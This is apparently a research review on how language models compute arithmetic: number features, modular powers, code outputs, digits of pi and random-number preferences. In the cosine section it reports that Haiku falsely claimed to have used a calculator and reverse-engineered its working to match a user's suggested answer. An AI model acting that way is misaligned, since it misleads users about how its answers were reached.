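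The structure therefore accompanies success, but neither study shows that the network uses it to multiply. Bai and colleagues did not intervene on the waves. Satariyan and colleagues copied complete vectors, which contain more information than the position on the ring. A stronger test would rebuild a vector from its position on the ring alone, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with the helix in GPT-J.

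The mistakes that the network with spaces still makes are consistent with a circular code. Most are in the middle digits, and nearly all are off by one, which would happen if a point landed slightly too far round a circle. But a carry that was off by one would cause the same error.

### The last digit of 7^2026

The number 7^2026 has 1,713 digits, but its last digit is easy to find. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, so the answer depends only on the remainder when the exponent is divided by 4. For 2026 the remainder is 2, so the last digit is 9, the same as in 7² = 49.

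Fu and colleagues' probes could usually read the necessary remainder from the embeddings of single-token numbers in Llama 3 models. If a tokenizer splits 2026 into *a* = 202 and *b* = 6, the number is 10*a* + *b*, which has the same remainder modulo 4 as 2*a* + *b*. The model would then need to know only whether *a* is even and what remainder *b* leaves. For powers, though, the evidence so far shows only that the remainder can be read, not that models use it.

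How much a model needs to know about the exponent depends on the base:

| Last digit of the base | Last digits of its powers | What matters about the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 5 or 6 | Always the same | Nothing |
| 4 or 9 | 4, 6 or 9, 1 | Whether it is odd or even |
| 2, 3, 7 or 8 | A cycle of four | Its remainder modulo 4 |

This suggests a simple test. If a model uses only the exponent's parity, it should do well on powers of 4 and 9 but get only about half of the powers of 7 right. It should confuse 9 with 1, and 7 with 3, but not 9 with 7. If it instead uses the remainder modulo 4, it should do equally well on all the bases, and removing that remainder from its internal vectors should produce exactly these confusions.

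A brief search found no study showing that a pretrained language model uses this route, and none that examines the model's errors on such questions. These exercises are common in textbooks, so a model may also have memorised some of the answers.

The closest work uses small networks trained for the purpose. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained a four-layer transformer to compute remainders of powers. Its accuracy rose suddenly on several related moduli at once, which suggests that it had learned some structure they share. For powers without a modulus, a group of attention heads in the last layer was enough for full performance.

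In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) looked for circles in one-layer transformers that multiply modulo composite numbers such as 165. As in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, multiplication becomes a rotation if the numbers are in the right order around the circle. For example, with the last digits 1, 7, 9 and 3 in that order, multiplying by 7 is always a quarter turn. The last digit of 7^2026 is then 2,026 quarter turns from 1, or 506 full turns and two quarter turns, which ends at 9.

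Multiplying by an even number or by 5 doesn't fit on this circle, because it can give different numbers the same last digit. For example, 5 × 1 and 5 × 3 both end in 5. Chen and colleagues therefore sort the numbers by the largest factor they share with the modulus. For last digits, the groups are {1, 3, 7, 9}, {2, 4, 6, 8}, {5} and {0}. The second group has its own circle, on which 6 acts like 1, because multiplying any number in the group by 6 leaves its last digit unchanged.

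In the network trained on modulus 165, the embeddings of each larger group showed this kind of order. When Chen and colleagues rearranged the numbers by their multiplicative structure, a few frequencies accounted for over 94% of the power. So a transformer can learn circles that suit multiplication, but in these networks each number was a separate token, and they were trained only on multiplication. They also learned to multiply just two numbers at a time, whereas 7^2026 would take thousands of such steps without the shortcut through the exponent.

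### What a short program prints

The two sides of an assertion in Python are supposed to be equal, so completing "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" means predicting the expression's value. In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for this line, Haiku's features for 4 + 5 both push towards the output 9 and feed the multiplication that gives 27. The same lookup features can therefore work in many calculations, as long as something else keeps the model from writing 9 too early.

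Lindsey and colleagues say this graph suggests a general strategy. They describe no intervention for this prompt, so the strategy remains a hypothesis about Haiku. One could test it by replacing the features for 4 + 5 with those for 4 + 3, which should change the answer from 27 to 21. In the journal citation example, a similar replacement changed the last digit of the year as expected.

For code with a single operation, there is an intervention, because the shared neurons that Naganna and colleagues switched off matter in Python too. The Llama 3 models were also much better at multiplying in Python than in the other two formats. The table shows what percentage of 2,520 products below 1,000 they got right:

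| Model | Symbols | Python | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

The format must therefore affect how well a model uses its arithmetic neurons. Naganna and colleagues corrected 80–85% of the failures in Llama-3-8B by copying the activity of the shared neurons from a product solved in Python to the same product written in symbols. In all three formats, a linear probe could also first read most answers at layer 19.

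Real programs usually take many more steps, and once a program is long enough, a model answering in one pass can't work through them all. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) uses activation patching to trace how models do multi-step arithmetic without writing down the steps, and concludes that they rely on shortcuts.

Size and remainders could provide such a shortcut for some programs. Suppose a program adds the squares of the numbers from 0 to 99. The total is close to 100³/3, or about 333,000. The last digits of the squares repeat every ten numbers and add up to 45 each time, so the ten repetitions add up to 450 and the total must end in 0. The program prints 328,350. The approximate size and the last digit are easy to compute, but they only narrow the answer down, much as in long multiplication. None of the experiments described here tests whether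 a model guesses this way.

### A cosine with no visible calculation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku a question involving cos(23423). Haiku wrote in its working that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. They found no sign of a calculation in the attribution graph for the value it wrote, and concluded that Haiku was just guessing.

The known number features would be little help in computing the cosine of 23,423. If the angle is in radians, cosine repeats every 2π, or about 6.283, so the model would need to compute where 23,423 falls in a cycle of that length. It falls 5.568 past 3,727 full cycles, which gives a cosine of about 0.755. But all the circles that researchers have tested in GPT-J and Llama have periods that divide evenly into 10 or 100.

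Lindsey and colleagues point out that the cosine of a random angle is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near 0, and that Haiku might have learned this. The first decimal digit is 9 for about 29% of random angles and 0 for only about 6%, so Haiku could guess better than chance without using any feature of 23,423. Lindsey and colleagues could not rule this out, because the graph leaves out part of the model's computation. The evidence that Haiku guessed is therefore the absence of a visible pattern, which is weaker evidence than an intervention would provide.

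In a variant of the question, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 ÷ 5. This time the researchers intervened, and suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the answer away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku changed its working to reach the new one. Arithmetic features therefore drove this guess, but they operated on the user's number rather than the angle.

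### Distant digits of π

No one knows how to predict a digit of π from the remainders of its position, such as whether the position is even or ends in 7. Each of the ten possible digits therefore keeps a probability of about 1/10, and Garrabrant and colleagues likewise recommend assigning a 50% probability to a very late digit being even.

Earlier digits don't help a model predict the next one either. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model read the binary digits of π and predicted each next digit. The loss on each prediction is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct digit, so giving 0 and 1 equal probability yields a loss of exactly one bit. The model's loss stayed at one bit throughout, so it found no pattern in the digits.

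A model can still memorise digits. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trained a model on true statements about individual digits, such as "That's an even number", with early digits appearing more often than late ones. It then sampled 120 of the model's statements about each of the first 3,000 digits to test whether the model's confidence predicted how often it was wrong. The share of false statements usually stayed within the limit implied by the paper's measure of confidence. This tests whether a model's confidence reflects which digits it has learned, but not how it picks a digit it hasn't learned.

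A guess about an unknown digit might come from the same habits as a choice where any number would do. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, the October 2026 study of such choices, asked open models with up to 8 billion parameters for a random integer between 1 and *N*, with *N* from 5 to 100. Instead of collecting many answers, it calculated the probability that each model gave to every number, *P*(*n*), and measured how far these probabilities were from equal:

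distance = ½ Σ |*P*(*n*) − 1/*N*|

The distance is 0 when every number is equally likely, and it comes close to 1 when the model always gives the same answer.

The study compared 15 base models, trained only to continue text, with versions further trained to follow requests, a step called instruction tuning. Tuning made the choice less even in all 15 pairs. For numbers up to 30, the base version of OLMo-2-7B was nearly even, with a distance of 0.063. Tuning raised Gemma 3 4B's distance from 0.135 to 0.966, and the tuned model answered 17 almost every time.

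The next table shows the typical preferences for numbers up to 100. In the first three rows, 1 means that the models chose these numbers exactly as often as an even choice would. The last row shows how many times as likely an odd number was as an even one, leaving out multiples of 5, the endpoints and each model's favourite number:

| Numbers | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 100 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
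| Multiples of 10 below 100 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Odd compared with even | 1.16 | 2.09 |

The preference for odd numbers is less certain than the others. It fell from 2.09 to 1.20 when the study excluded each tuned model's top three numbers instead of only its top one.

Tuning did not give the models the same most likely number. Between 1 and 10, it was 7 for most tuned models, but between 1 and 100 even the most common result, 42, occurred in only 13 of 33 tests of tuned models. With tuning, the probability of choosing 17 between 1 and 30 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. Qwen3-1.7B chose 17 most often before tuning, but chose 15 more than 99% of the time afterwards.

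Features with periods 2 and 10 could help a model avoid round numbers and prefer odd ones. They could not explain why it avoids the endpoints, because the upper endpoint changes with the question. The study measured only the models' outputs, so the link to internal features is speculation. It also included no questions about π, and a model may treat a question with a correct answer differently from a request for a random number.

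If these habits carry over, they would hardly affect accuracy. A model that answers 7 for every distant digit of π is right about 10% of the time, the same as one that spreads its guesses evenly. But if it gives 7 a probability near 1, it is badly overconfident.

Habits can also come from the frequency of digits in training text. *Benford's Curse* (2025) investigates this as a source of wrong numbers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In one example, the model had to double the last number in a list ending in 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, but it picked 1.81 as the last number. It picked correctly from another list, which ended in 1.05. These two answers are consistent with a preference for numbers that begin with 1, but they could have other causes.

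### Changing a number feature and asking for a probability

A model can express uncertainty through the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, and it can also state a probability in words. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) distinguishes the two using arithmetic questions such as 952 − 55. A model might answer the question and then give "61%" as its confidence.

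Interventions on number features can change the first kind, as Ameisen and colleagues showed by suppressing Haiku's feature for 6 plus 9. A brief search found no study that changes a number feature and then measures the probability the model states.

Two studies measure stated confidence after an intervention, but neither changes number features. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) altered the internal state of Gemma 3 27B and recorded how much its stated confidence changed on a scale from 0 to 100. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) strengthened 20 features linked to uncertainty in Qwen3-4B while it answered questions about probable and improbable events. Its wording became less certain, especially for the improbable events.

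Researchers could combine the two kinds of experiment by suppressing the last-digit features while a model adds 36 and 59, then prompting it to rate its confidence in the answer. If stated confidence depends on the same features as the answer, it should fall as the probability spreads over neighbouring numbers. If it stayed high, it would have to come from something else, such as how easy the question looks.
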